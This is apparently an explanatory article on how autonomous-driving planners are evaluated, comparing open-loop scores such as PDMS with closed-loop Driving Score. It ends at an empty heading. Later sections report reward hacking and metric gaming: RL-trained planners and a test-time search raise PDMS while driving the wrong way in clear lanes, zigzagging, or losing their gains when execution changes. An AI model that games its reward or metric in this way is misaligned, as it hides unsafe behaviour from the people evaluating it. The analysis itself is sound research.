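Some laws make compliance with traffic rules a condition for allowing automated vehicles on the road. Texas requires the vehicle to be capable of obeying its traffic laws, and the European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires the driving system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. A company can meet such a requirement on paper and still have cars that illegally pass stopped school buses, because a car that is capable of obeying the law may not always do so.

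Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separately requires that a self-driving vehicle be able to travel "safely" and "legally". It defines travelling legally as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This definition allows for the occasional justified violation, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Under other rules, violations serve as evidence after deployment. Ordinary traffic tickets need a driver, so California has allowed police since July 2026 to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. NHTSA treats violations as possible signs of a safety defect. In its letter to Waymo, it wrote that failing to comply with school bus laws may increase the risk of crashes and injuries, and it asked how the company measures its cars' compliance with school bus signals.

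## Do benchmark scores predict how a planner drives?

Before a planner drives on public roads, its developers mostly have benchmark scores to judge it by. Open-loop scores are the easiest to get, because a program can compute them from recordings. A closed-loop test of one planner takes hours in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and the result varies from run to run. Developers would therefore like open-loop scores to predict closed-loop ones, and researchers can check whether they do by scoring the same planners both ways.

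### Distance from a human driver's path

For years the usual open-loop score was displacement error, the distance between the path a planner proposes and the path a human driver took in the same scene. If p(t) is the planned position at time t and h(t) is the human's, the average over T moments is:

displacement error = (1/T) Σ |p(t) − h(t)|

Suppose one plan follows the human's path but stays 1 metre behind, and another stays level with the human but 1 metre to the right, into a row of parked cars. Both have a displacement error of 1 metre, but only the second hits anything. A plan that passes a stopped van on the left when the human passed it on the right could have an error of 3 metres and still be safe.

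Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested a similar measure. They trained 45 neural networks to steer a simulated car, varying the amount of training data, network depth and other settings. For each network, they computed the average squared difference between its steering angle and an expert's on recorded images. Then they had each network steer the car on 25 trips through an unfamiliar town and counted how many it completed.

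Codevilla and colleagues found an absolute correlation of only 0.39 between steering error and completed trips in the half of their results with the lowest error. Using only that half may have weakened the correlation, since those networks were more alike. Still, two of the networks had the same steering error of 0.0066 in the new town, but one completed 1 trip and the other completed 14. Average error can hide a brief mistake at a critical moment. In another pair with similar errors, one network crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

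Recordings of good driving also leave out the situations that a planner's own mistakes create. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem distribution shift. When Codevilla and colleagues added images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side, which resemble the view from a car that has gone off course, the correlation rose to 0.77.

In 2023, Zhai and colleagues showed that a planner could get a good displacement error without seeing the road. Their network, AD-MLP, received only the car's own motion, yet it matched the best planners on nuScenes, a popular set of recordings. About 75% of nuScenes scenes involve simple straight driving (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024, *NAVSIM*), so continuing as before was usually close to what the human did. But AD-MLP did not complete any route successfully on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive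 (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *iPad*).

Similarly, the planner with the best open-loop score in the 2023 nuPlan competition drove poorly in the closed-loop test, according to Wang and colleagues. Their comparison of NAVSIM with Bench2Drive is the main evidence on newer planners. Among the seven planners whose displacement errors they list, UniAD has a smaller error than Hydra-NeXt (0.73 metres versus 0.92) but a lower closed-loop score (37.7 out of 100 versus 65.9).

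A rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and closed-loop score, although the figures in their table give about −0.14. Both values are negative, as they should be if planners with lower error drive better, but both are weak.

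A very large displacement error still suggests that a planner drives poorly. On Bench2Drive's own recordings, AD-MLP had an error of 3.64 metres, by far the largest of the planners that Guo and colleagues list, and it also had the lowest closed-loop score. Among planners with errors of around 1 metre, displacement error is a poor guide to which one drives better. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, conclude from a review of the field that displacement errors alone are limited evidence of safe driving.

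### How the PDM Score works

NAVSIM's designers replaced the distance from a human's path with checks on what would happen if the car followed the plan. Their PDM Score (PDMS) combines five subscores, each between 0 and 1:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

| Subscore | How the benchmark computes it |
|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | 0 if the car hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian and is at fault, 0.5 if it hits a static object, otherwise 1 |
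| DAC, drivable area compliance | 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
| EP, ego progress | Distance travelled along the route, divided by an estimate of how far the car could safely have gone, up to a maximum of 1 |
| TTC, time-to-collision | 0 if TTC falls below about one second at any moment, otherwise 1 |
| C, comfort | 0 if the car breaks a comfort limit, otherwise 1 |

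The estimate of safe progress comes from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that knows the true positions of everything in the scene.

In a scene with no faults and a progress of 0.8, the score is (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.917. If TTC drops below the threshold in the same scene, the score falls to (4 + 0 + 2) / 12 = 0.5. A car that stays still makes no progress but can pass every other check, which gives it 7 / 12 = 0.583, a higher score than the car that made good progress but had one close call.

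The benchmark averages these scores over about 12,000 test scenes, so a planner can offset collisions by making more progress. Hitting something in 1% of scenes lowers its average score by roughly one point out of 100. The planner can regain that point by raising its average progress by about 2.4 points.

A planner can nearly match the human drivers' PDMS while losing points for different reasons. *VAULT* (Xing, Ke et al., 2026) reports a PDMS of 94.6 for its planner, almost level with the human drivers' 94.8. The humans lose nearly all their points on progress, where they score 87.5 and Vault scores 92.9. But Vault's collision subscore is 99.0, so it had an at-fault collision in at least 1% of scenes, or about 120 of them. The humans' collision subscore is 100, partly because the benchmark's designers removed scenes in which the human's PDMS was below 0.8 (80 on the scale used here).

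The choice of scenes affects planners' scores even more. The constant-speed baseline gets a PDMS of 79 on unfiltered recordings, where the human drivers get 91, but about 22 on the filtered scenes.

Dauner and colleagues tested how well PDMS predicts closed-loop results using 151 planners, 37 rule-based and 114 learned. They ran each planner in nuPlan's simulator on 396 scenarios, normally for 15 seconds each. For all five types of planner, PDMS agreed with the closed-loop score better than nuPlan's older distance-based score did.

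However, PDMS is a reimplementation of nuPlan's closed-loop score, so the two share most of their components. The experiment is good evidence that a four-second open-loop calculation can approximate a longer closed-loop one, but it doesn't show whether those components correlate with crashes. The test also left out perception errors such as those in the Tempe crash, because nuPlan's simulator doesn't generate camera images and the planners received the true positions of the objects around them.

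### The extended score and its filter

PDMS ignores traffic lights and the direction of travel. NAVSIM's second version adds both to an extended score, EPDMS:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

DDC stands for driving direction compliance, TLC for traffic light compliance and LK for lane keeping. HC and EC are comfort checks, which Li and colleagues call history comfort and extended comfort. A clean scene with a progress score of 0.8 now scores 15 / 16 = 0.94, slightly more than before, because progress has a smaller share of the weight.

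The extended score also has a filter that removes the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene. For example, a planner that moves into the oncoming lane to pass a parked lorry would normally fail the driving-direction check and score 0 for the scene. If the human driver did the same, the filter sets that subscore to 1.

This simple filter allows for justified violations without searching for a better trajectory, but it assumes the human had a good reason for breaking the rule. If the human drove carelessly, the filter ignores the same carelessness in the planner. It could also ignore a violation that the planner commits at a different moment in the scene, when the human's reason no longer applies.

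Small changes to the filter can move scores by more than the gaps between leading planners. A software correction that changed how the filter behaves raised Vault's score from 88.3 to 91.2 with no change in its driving. The correction may also have reversed some rankings. In results Xing and colleagues collected from other papers, DiffusionDriveV2 leads DiffusionDrive 85.5 to 84.7 under the original software but trails it 87.5 to 88.2 under the corrected version.

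### How Bench2Drive scores a drive

Bench2Drive tests planners in CARLA on 220 routes, each about 150 metres long and containing a hazard. Its main result, Driving Score, is the average over all routes of:

route score = percentage of the route completed × a penalty factor for each infraction

The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that completes the route but hits a vehicle scores 100 × 0.60 = 60, and if it also runs a red light, it scores 42. A car that completes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, the same as one that breaks no rules but stops halfway.

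The benchmark also reports a Success Rate, which *DriveDPO* (2025) defines as the share of routes on which the car reaches its destination within the time limit and without a traffic violation.

Researchers use two versions of Driving Score. The older one, from a CARLA competition, multiplies the score by 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly. Two such penalties reduce the score of a completed route to 49, just below the score for hitting a pedestrian. Bench2Drive's version reports speed separately and allows more time, so the same planner usually gets a higher score. Hydra-NeXt gets 65.9 under the older version and 73.9 under the newer one. The newer version can still penalise a slow car if the car runs out of time.

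### Eight planners on both benchmarks

Wang and colleagues found eight planners with published results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. They used the newer version of Driving Score. The last row gives each column's rank correlation with Driving Score.

| Planner | Collisions (NC) | Road area (DAC) | TTC | Progress (EP) | PDMS | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
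| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 96.8 | 94.9 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| Rank correlation | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.90 | |

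To calculate a rank correlation, order the planners by each score and let d be the difference between a planner's two positions. For n planners without ties:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

SafeDrive's ranks by PDMS and Driving Score differ by two places. Four other planners' ranks differ by one place, and three planners have the same rank on both. The squared differences add up to 4 + 4 = 8, so the rank correlation is 1 − 48 / 504 = 0.90.

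PDMS is a far better predictor than displacement error. A developer choosing between planners with PDMS values of 84 and 93 could reasonably expect the second to do better on Bench2Drive. But a correlation from eight planners is uncertain, and PDMS is less helpful for choosing between planners with similar values. For example, SparseDriveV2 scores 1.5 points lower than DriveSuprim on PDMS but 6 points higher on Driving Score.

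The collision subscore has the weakest correlation of the five columns. This may be because six of the eight planners score between 98.1 and 98.6, which leaves little variation to correlate. Collisions still matter to Driving Score, which directly penalises them, so a planner that crashed in 10% of NAVSIM's scenes would probably do badly on Bench2Drive too.

Comfort is missing from the table because every planner gets nearly full marks. Wang and colleagues found that NC × DAC × EP, a formula without comfort or TTC, predicts the order of the planners exactly as well as PDMS does. They warn that this could change if future planners differ more in these respects. The finding also depends on Driving Score, which has no penalty for near misses, so a planner that often comes within a second of a crash but never has one loses no points. A subscore for near misses can therefore seem redundant when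 it is judged by how well it predicts Driving Score, even if near misses on real roads lead to injuries.

The two scores in each row may not belong to the same trained policy. Guo and colleagues, for example, trained their planner iPad on NAVSIM's recordings for one benchmark and on Bench2Drive's for the other. The developers of the eight planners probably did something similar. If so, the correlation indicates that designs that work well on one benchmark tend to work well on the other, which is a weaker claim than saying a particular trained network will drive well.

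### Why SafeDrive falls behind

SafeDrive beats Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 on every subscore in the table, but its Driving Score is 7 points below Hydra-NeXt's and 9 points below VADv2's. Reweighting the subscores could not correct this, because any formula that rewards higher subscores must rank SafeDrive above both. Among the five planners for which Wang and colleagues list an extended score, SafeDrive has the second-highest extended score but the lowest Driving Score.

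Wang and colleagues argue that the drop occurs because SafeDrive avoids collisions so conservatively that it loses points in the closed loop for driving slowly and running out of time. That could happen in principle, since a planner that waits for a very large gap at a junction can score very well over four seconds and still be waiting when its time runs out.

However, the evidence for this explanation is weak. The version of Driving Score in the table doesn't include the penalty for driving slowly. SafeDrive also makes more progress on NAVSIM than the two planners that overtake it in the ranking (a subscore of 84.3, against 81.8 and 82.3). Its progress is low only compared with SparseDriveV2 and DriveSuprim.

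Part of the gap could be chance. Wang and colleagues estimate that Driving Score varies by about 5 points when researchers repeat the test with different random seeds, and most published figures come from a single run. The planners also use different image-processing networks and sensors. To find out whether caution is responsible, someone would have to rerun SafeDrive and record how often it timed out or blocked traffic.

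Progress is the best single predictor only when the planner SafeDrive is included. Without SafeDrive, the correlation for road area rises from 0.71 to 0.93, overtaking the correlation for progress, which rises to 0.89.

### Comparing versions of one planner

A developer often has to choose between versions of one planner rather than between designs. Guo and colleagues studied this choice using 20 checkpoints of the planner iPad, which are copies of its network saved during training. They scored each checkpoint's three-second plans against Bench2Drive recordings, then tested how it drove in closed loop.

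The overall open-loop score and the progress subscore correlated positively with closed-loop results. The collision, time-to-collision (TTC) and comfort subscores correlated negatively, so checkpoints that looked safer in the open-loop test tended to do worse in the closed-loop test.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the behavior of the other cars may explain the collision and TTC results. Those cars replay their recorded movements in the open-loop test but react to the planner in the simulator. Suppose a checkpoint pulls into a busy lane in front of another car. In the replay, that car keeps going and hits it. In the simulator, that car may brake and let it merge. A more cautious checkpoint would do better in the replay but might never get into the lane in the simulator.

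The paper attributes the comfort result to the many hazards in Bench2Drive that require abrupt braking. A checkpoint that braked too gently would score better on comfort but collide more often.

Both explanations are plausible, but Guo and colleagues did not test them. All the checkpoints came from the second half of training, when the planner's behaviour had stabilised, so they may have differed little. The progress subscore partly reflects safety as well as speed, because a plan gets credit only if it stays on the road and avoids collisions, and it loses credit for going either further than the expert or less far. This may help to explain why the progress subscore predicted closed-loop results better than the collision subscore did.

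Results from Waymo are more encouraging about comparisons within one family of models. In a 2025 technical report, which Wang and colleagues summarise, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained models of one architecture with increasing amounts of data and computing power. Open-loop loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce, fell along with the rate of closed-loop failures. Both followed curves of this form:

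η = aCᵇ + K

C is the amount of computing used in training, b is negative, and K is a floor that more computing can't get below. If open-loop loss and failures both fall steadily as C grows, a developer can use the loss, which takes little computing to measure, to estimate how much a larger model of the same design will reduce failures.

The relationship between open-loop loss and failure rate does not hold across architectures, because two designs with the same loss can have different failure rates. Suppose one design's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5 and its failures fall from 10 to 6 per thousand runs. These figures can't be used to predict the failure rate of another design with a loss of 1.5, which might fail 3 times or 12 times per thousand runs.

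The Waymo and iPad results are compatible. Waymo's models varied in size, so some were probably much better than others, and an overall measure such as loss could detect those differences. The iPad checkpoints were all similar, and Guo and colleagues looked at specific safety subscores from an unrealistic replay. Together, the studies suggest that an open-loop score is safer for predicting large improvements within a design than for choosing between its last few checkpoints.

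### Driving Score is also a proxy

A high correlation with Driving Score is useful only to the extent that Driving Score measures something important. Its treatment of slow driving shows how much the score depends on its designers' choices. The table combines results for four planners from Wang et al. and Guo et al.

| Planner | Speed compared with nearby traffic | Driving Score with slowness penalty | Driving Score without it |
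|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkTwice | 69% | 39.9 | 62.4 |
| DriveAdapter | 70% | 42.9 | 64.2 |
| UniAD | 129% | 37.7 | 45.8 |
| VAD | 158% | 39.4 | 42.4 |

ThinkTwice leads VAD by 20 points without the penalty, but the two planners are practically level with it. The two versions also have different time limits, so the penalty may not explain the whole change, but the slower planners lose far more than the faster ones. An open-loop score could predict one version well and the other badly.

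Driving slowly can be dangerous, for example when it surprises the driver behind, but it can also be the safest choice near a school. A fixed penalty for slow driving is the same in both cases. The collision penalties also don't vary with impact speed.

Driving Score also depends on the simulator's assumptions about how other people drive. If the simulated drivers nearly always brake for a car that pushes into a gap, a planner can get a high Driving Score by relying on them to do so. An open-loop score that predicts Driving Score well would then favour planners that do this. On a real road, some drivers would not brake in time.

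The correlations here come entirely from recordings and simulators, not crash records, and Guo and colleagues list the lack of real-world closed-loop tests as a limitation of their work. Even a perfect rank correlation between PDMS and Driving Score would therefore show only that the two proxies rank planners in the same order, and both could still rank a more dangerous planner first.

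## What happens when a policy is trained on the metric?

Many developers now use the PDM Score (PDMS) to train planners as well as to compare them. In imitation learning, a network learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recordings. In reinforcement learning, the network tries out plans, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring plans more likely. When that score is PDMS, the planner learns to do whatever raises it.

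Training a policy on a metric can make the metric less informative even if its formula stays the same. Suppose a planner trained by imitation produces 1,000 plans, 50 of which stray onto the wrong side of the road, and 45 of those 50 also leave the road or hit something. A score that penalizes only collisions and road departures penalizes 90% of the wrong-way plans, even though it doesn't measure direction. Training on that score removes those 45. The other 5 score well, and if they also make slightly faster progress, training makes them more common. If the 5 become 60, wrong-way driving is more frequent than before, and the score penalizes none of it.

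Zhu and colleagues looked for such effects in planners whose developers had released versions from before and after this training. The problem predates these benchmarks. Researchers used to write a new reward function for each project, often with worse flaws.

### Rewards written by hand

In 2021 Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and devised eight sanity checks for reward functions. In 13 of the papers, part of the reward was given for behaviour that the designers thought would help, rather than for outcomes such as arriving or not crashing. Some rewarded overtaking, and others penalised steering away from straight ahead or leaving the centre of the lane. According to one of the papers, on a racing game, its reward kept the cars in the middle of the track and away from the best racing line.

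Another check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Everyone would rank the parked car higher, but seven of the nine reward functions for which Knox and colleagues could do the calculation gave the crash the higher total. The reward function in the 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA simulator gave one point per metre of progress. On a 1 km route, crashing halfway earned 501 points and staying parked earned none. Knox and colleagues read the crash penalty as 0.00002 points, which the car could earn back by driving 0.02 millimetres.

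Completing the route earned 1,003 points, so a policy that could drive perfectly gained nothing by crashing. But a policy that couldn't yet avoid crashing scored higher by setting off than by staying parked.

The other two reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk each would allow. One, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues about crossing junctions, gave −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that a car that never moves runs out of time after 20.

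| Drive | Time steps | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 20 | −0.2 + 1 | 0.8 |
| Stays put | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 | −0.1 − 10 | −10.1 |

Let p be the chance of a safe crossing at which setting off and staying put earn the same on average:

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), and therefore p = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835

A policy earns more reward than one that refuses to drive if it makes more than about five safe crossings for each crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so this threshold is one collision every 110 metres or so, including the half crossing that ends in the crash.

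All nine reward functions allowed a higher crash rate than Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17, and even the strictest allowed a rate about 2,000 times as high. The comparison is rough, especially for a reward function that covers only junctions, but the gap is too large for this imprecision to change the result for any of the nine.

The collision penalty in the junction reward would have to be about 18,000 instead of 10 to limit the tolerated crash rate to one in 10,000 crossings. Designers have some reason to avoid such a large penalty, because a policy that crashes often early in training would learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves.

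For eight of the papers, the researchers explained how they had chosen their reward, and in every case they had adjusted it by trial and error until the learned policy looked satisfactory. This probably prevents the most obvious reward hacking, where a policy exploits a loophole in the reward, for example by driving in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. But hand-tuning also fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one set of roads, and nobody knows how it will work with others.

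Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found several of the same weaknesses. Nine of the publications it reviewed left comfort out of the reward. A common design penalised a light bump as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. The review called for a standard way to validate reward functions, which the field lacked. Some recent rewards measure outcomes more directly. The reward in *CLEAR* (2026) multiplies route completion by penalty factors, much as Bench2Drive does, and a collision or red-light violation ends the drive and adds a further penalty.

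### From a plan to a score

PDMS passes the parked-car check easily, since a car that causes a crash with another vehicle scores 0. It has gaps of a different kind. Zhu and colleagues describe the scoring of a plan u as a chain of four steps:

score = G(h(m(T(u))))

| Step | What happens in NAVSIM |
|---|---|
| T, execution | A controller steers a simulated car along the plan for four seconds |
| m, measurement | Software measures the car's motion, such as its peak jerk |
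| h, subscore | A rule turns each measurement into a number from 0 to 1 |
| G, aggregation | The PDMS formula multiplies and averages the subscores |

Suppose one plan brakes abruptly, with a jerk of 9 m/s³, and another brakes gently, with a jerk of 2 m/s³. The controller might soften the abrupt plan until the simulated car's jerk is only 3 m/s³. That is below the comfort limit of 4.13 m/s³, so both plans get a comfort subscore of 1 and, if nothing else differs, the same PDMS.

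For a measured behaviour D with a subscore c = h(D), the effect of a small change on the score S is a product of two sensitivities:

∂S/∂D = ∂G/∂c × h′(D)

The sensitivity ∂G/∂c is zero if the formula omits the behaviour, and h′(D) is zero if the measurement is safely within a pass/fail limit. Even when both are large, the controller may remove the difference between two plans before anything measures it. Zhu and colleagues call these three possibilities blind spots and tested each one separately.

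### Omission

PDMS gives no weight to the direction of travel. To find out how much wrong-way driving this allows, Zhu and colleagues took paths that followed the correct lane and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres, keeping the speed the same. They used the map to confirm that the shifted paths went against the traffic. They kept only pairs of original and shifted paths in which both avoided collisions, stayed on the road, made nearly equal progress and had identical TTC and comfort subscores.

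This left 42 pairs in 37 scenes. The wrong-way paths went against the traffic for an average of 8.80 metres, but the average PDMS of the two groups differed by only 0.000019 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the formula had multiplied the score by direction compliance, as NAVSIM's extended score does, the wrong-way paths would have lost 0.797 on average.

Driving into oncoming traffic often causes a collision, which PDMS penalises. The pairs show only that PDMS does not penalise wrong-way driving when the lane is clear for four seconds. Zhu and colleagues compared planners before and after reinforcement learning to see whether training makes them drive the wrong way in such cases. For DiffusionDrive, they compared two released versions, which may also differ in ways unrelated to this training.

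| Planner | PDMS | Direction compliance | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Every planner's PDMS rose, but direction compliance fell in both sizes of ReCogDrive and in DiffusionDrive. Qwen-Drive's direction compliance also fell slightly, which could be chance. ReCogDrive-2B's drop of 0.013 is equivalent to complete failure in about 160 more of the 12,146 test scenes. NoRD's direction compliance improved although its reward didn't include it, so behavior that the reward leaves out can get worse but doesn't always.

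### Thresholds

Because PDMS scores comfort as pass or fail, a planner can become rougher without losing points. Zhu and colleagues measured this in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator with Plan-R1, a planner trained by reinforcement learning on a similar score. When the surrounding cars reacted to the planner, its average peak jerk along the lane rose 24% after this training, from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³, while its comfort subscore fell only from 0.996 to 0.987. With replayed traffic, peak jerk rose 18% and the comfort subscore showed no clear change.

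These values are far below the comfort limit, so passengers might not notice the difference. Plan-R1 also stayed on the road and kept to speed limits more reliably after training.

Thresholds also leave many plans tied. The newer version of DiffusionDrive generates 800 candidate plans for each scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several candidates tied for the highest PDMS, 147 on average. Some of the tied plans were smooth and others zigzagged, with peak sideways acceleration ranging from 0.98 to 6.29 m/s². The comfort limit is 4.89 m/s², but no plan can fail NAVSIM's check against it, because NAVSIM's model of the car's motion always computes sideways acceleration as zero.

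### Execution

A NAVSIM plan is a list of positions at half-second intervals. Heading jitter measures how much such a plan zigzags. It adds up the changes in turning from one segment to the next:

jitter = Σ |θᵢ₊₁ − 2θᵢ + θᵢ₋₁|

Here θᵢ is the heading of segment i in radians. A straight line or a steady curve has no jitter. After training, ReCogDrive-2B's average jitter was 1.69 radians, which is what a plan would have if its heading swung back and forth by 8 degrees at every step. Before training, the equivalent swing was about 2.4 degrees.

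The controller smooths out most of the planned zigzags, which would be alarming if the car followed them exactly. It also smooths out changes of speed. The average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 m/s² before training to 2.84 m/s² afterwards, but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

Zhu and colleagues edited finished plans and confirmed that these features barely affect the score. In plans from the newer DiffusionDrive, they replaced each position except the first and last with the average of itself and its two neighbours. This removed at least 70% of the jitter but changed average PDMS by less than 0.01. In plans from Qwen-Drive, they evened out the speed along each path, which nearly halved the sharpest change of speed but changed PDMS by only 0.0002.

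The zigzags therefore contributed little to the higher scores. A plausible explanation for them is that reinforcement learning on PDMS removes the incentive for smooth plans that imitation of smooth human driving would provide, without replacing it. Qwen-Drive and NoRD fit this explanation. Qwen-Drive's reward included a term for staying close to the human's path, and its jitter rose only slightly. NoRD chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, and its jitter fell. But nobody has retrained these planners without those constraints to see whether jitter would rise.

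### A gain that reverses

Real cars also have controllers, so a planner that relies on one to smooth its plans may still drive well. This reliance is a problem if the benefit of training disappears when something other than that controller carries out the plans.

Zhu and colleagues tested this in closed loop on 288 scenes, chosen because another planner had failed in them. Each planner replanned every half second for four seconds while the other cars replayed their recorded movements. In the tracking condition, NAVSIM's controller steered a simulated car along each plan. In the playback condition, the simulator skipped the controller and set the car's position and speed to exactly those planned for half a second later. Each planner's first plan was the same in both conditions.

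| Planner | Tracking, before → after | Change | Playback, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |

For three of the four planners, training raised the closed-loop PDMS with tracking and lowered it with playback. With tracking, Qwen-Drive left the road in 66 of the 288 scenes before training and 27 afterwards. With playback, it left the road in 26 scenes before training and 111 afterwards. The trained planners' ranking with playback is the exact reverse of their ranking with tracking. Qwen-Drive is best with tracking and worst with playback, and NoRD is the opposite.

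Repeated replanning seems essential to Qwen-Drive's failure. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues made the trained version follow its opening plan for the whole scene. Switching between tracking and playback then changed its score by only 0.005.

With replanning, the trained planner kept increasing its speed while planning to slow down. The change in speed from one update to the next has two parts:

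change in speed = change the previous plan intended + revision by the new plan

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and its previous plan has it slowing to 9.5 m/s over the next half second. If the new plan sets a speed of 11.7 m/s for the end of that half second, the revision is +2.2 m/s and the car speeds up by 1.7 m/s. The next plan starts from this higher speed and may raise it again.

In earlier playback runs on nearly the same scenes, the trained planner predicted slowing down in 83% of its plans, yet its revisions averaged +2.18 m/s. Every revision was upward in 196 scenes, up from one before training. In one of those 196 scenes, the car approached a junction at 4.9 m/s, reached 17.1 m/s within four seconds and left the road. With tracking, the revisions averaged only +0.58 m/s.

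Tracking is more realistic than playback, which can move a vehicle in ways that its tyres and engine would not allow. The playback results therefore don't show that reinforcement learning made these planners dangerous. But a real car's controller will also differ from NAVSIM's, and the results don't establish how large that difference could be before the gains disappeared.

Some of the gain with tracking may come from the policy learning to make plans that the tracking controller follows well. Before reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive-2B scored 0.580 with tracking and 0.688 with playback, so the controller seems to have carried out its plans poorly. A gain of this kind would be useful mainly in cars with the same controller.

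### Why NoRD improved both times

NoRD may have gained in both conditions because its fixed set of human paths prevents the planner from inventing motions that no person would make. But NoRD also had more room to improve, since its PDMS after training was 0.846, still lower than ReCogDrive-2B's before training. Further training on the score might have produced the same problems in NoRD.

Jitter doesn't explain the difference between the planners either, since Qwen-Drive had the lowest jitter of the four after training but the largest loss with playback. Zhu and colleagues say their experiment doesn't show which features of the plans caused the reversals, and doesn't show that training selected the features the controller removes.

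The experiments also had only one released pair of versions for each planner, so they could not test whether retraining would give the same result. Replayed traffic probably did not cause the losses with playback, since the same three planners also did worse in earlier playback runs with reactive traffic. There was no such check for the tracking condition, and none of the experiments used a real car.

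Planners can also fail in closed loop for reasons unrelated to reinforcement learning. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that six leading planners of several kinds completed only 36% of turns on average in photorealistic simulators.

NoRD's results also show why a developer should check what caused a subscore to change. Its progress subscore rose by 0.091 after training, even though its plans became slower and shorter. A plan gets no credit for progress if it leaves the road or causes a crash with another vehicle. NoRD's plans avoided both in 92.3% of scenes after training, up from 81.7%, and progress within those scenes hardly changed.

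### Searching for a high score

A developer can also optimise a score without retraining the planner. TOAD, a method from *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), searches for a better plan while the car is driving. It starts with proposals from an existing planner, DrivoR, which can predict the subscores of any plan. TOAD generates 64 variations, keeps the 8 with the best predicted scores, generates 64 more that resemble those, and repeats this for ten rounds.

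The search exploits the missing direction check within one round. Zhu and colleagues tracked the plan with the highest predicted score through each round on 450 difficult scenes. After one round, its actual PDMS had risen by 0.008, but its direction compliance had fallen from 0.94 to 0.91 and its extended score, which includes direction, had fallen from 0.809 to 0.795.

TOAD penalises discomfort and distance from the planner's original proposals. If the average plan that the search settles on beats the best original proposal, TOAD uses it rather than the plan with the highest predicted score. After ten rounds, direction compliance was 0.931 for the plans TOAD used and 0.906 for the highest-scoring ones. In the closed-loop test on 288 scenes, TOAD raised DrivoR's score by 0.073 with tracking and 0.093 with playback. The penalties may have protected it, but Zhu and colleagues did not test TOAD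 without them.

The developers' own closed-loop tests of TOAD gave more mixed results. They used HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from real recordings, with scenes from four datasets. The overall driving score rose on three of them, with the clearest gain on nuScenes, from 39.7 to 49.9 out of 100. On Waymo's recordings it fell from 44.2 to 42.8. The collision subscore improved on all four datasets, but the car completed less of its route on three. The search apparently made the planner more cautious, which raised or lowered the overall score depending on the scenes.

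### Closing the gaps

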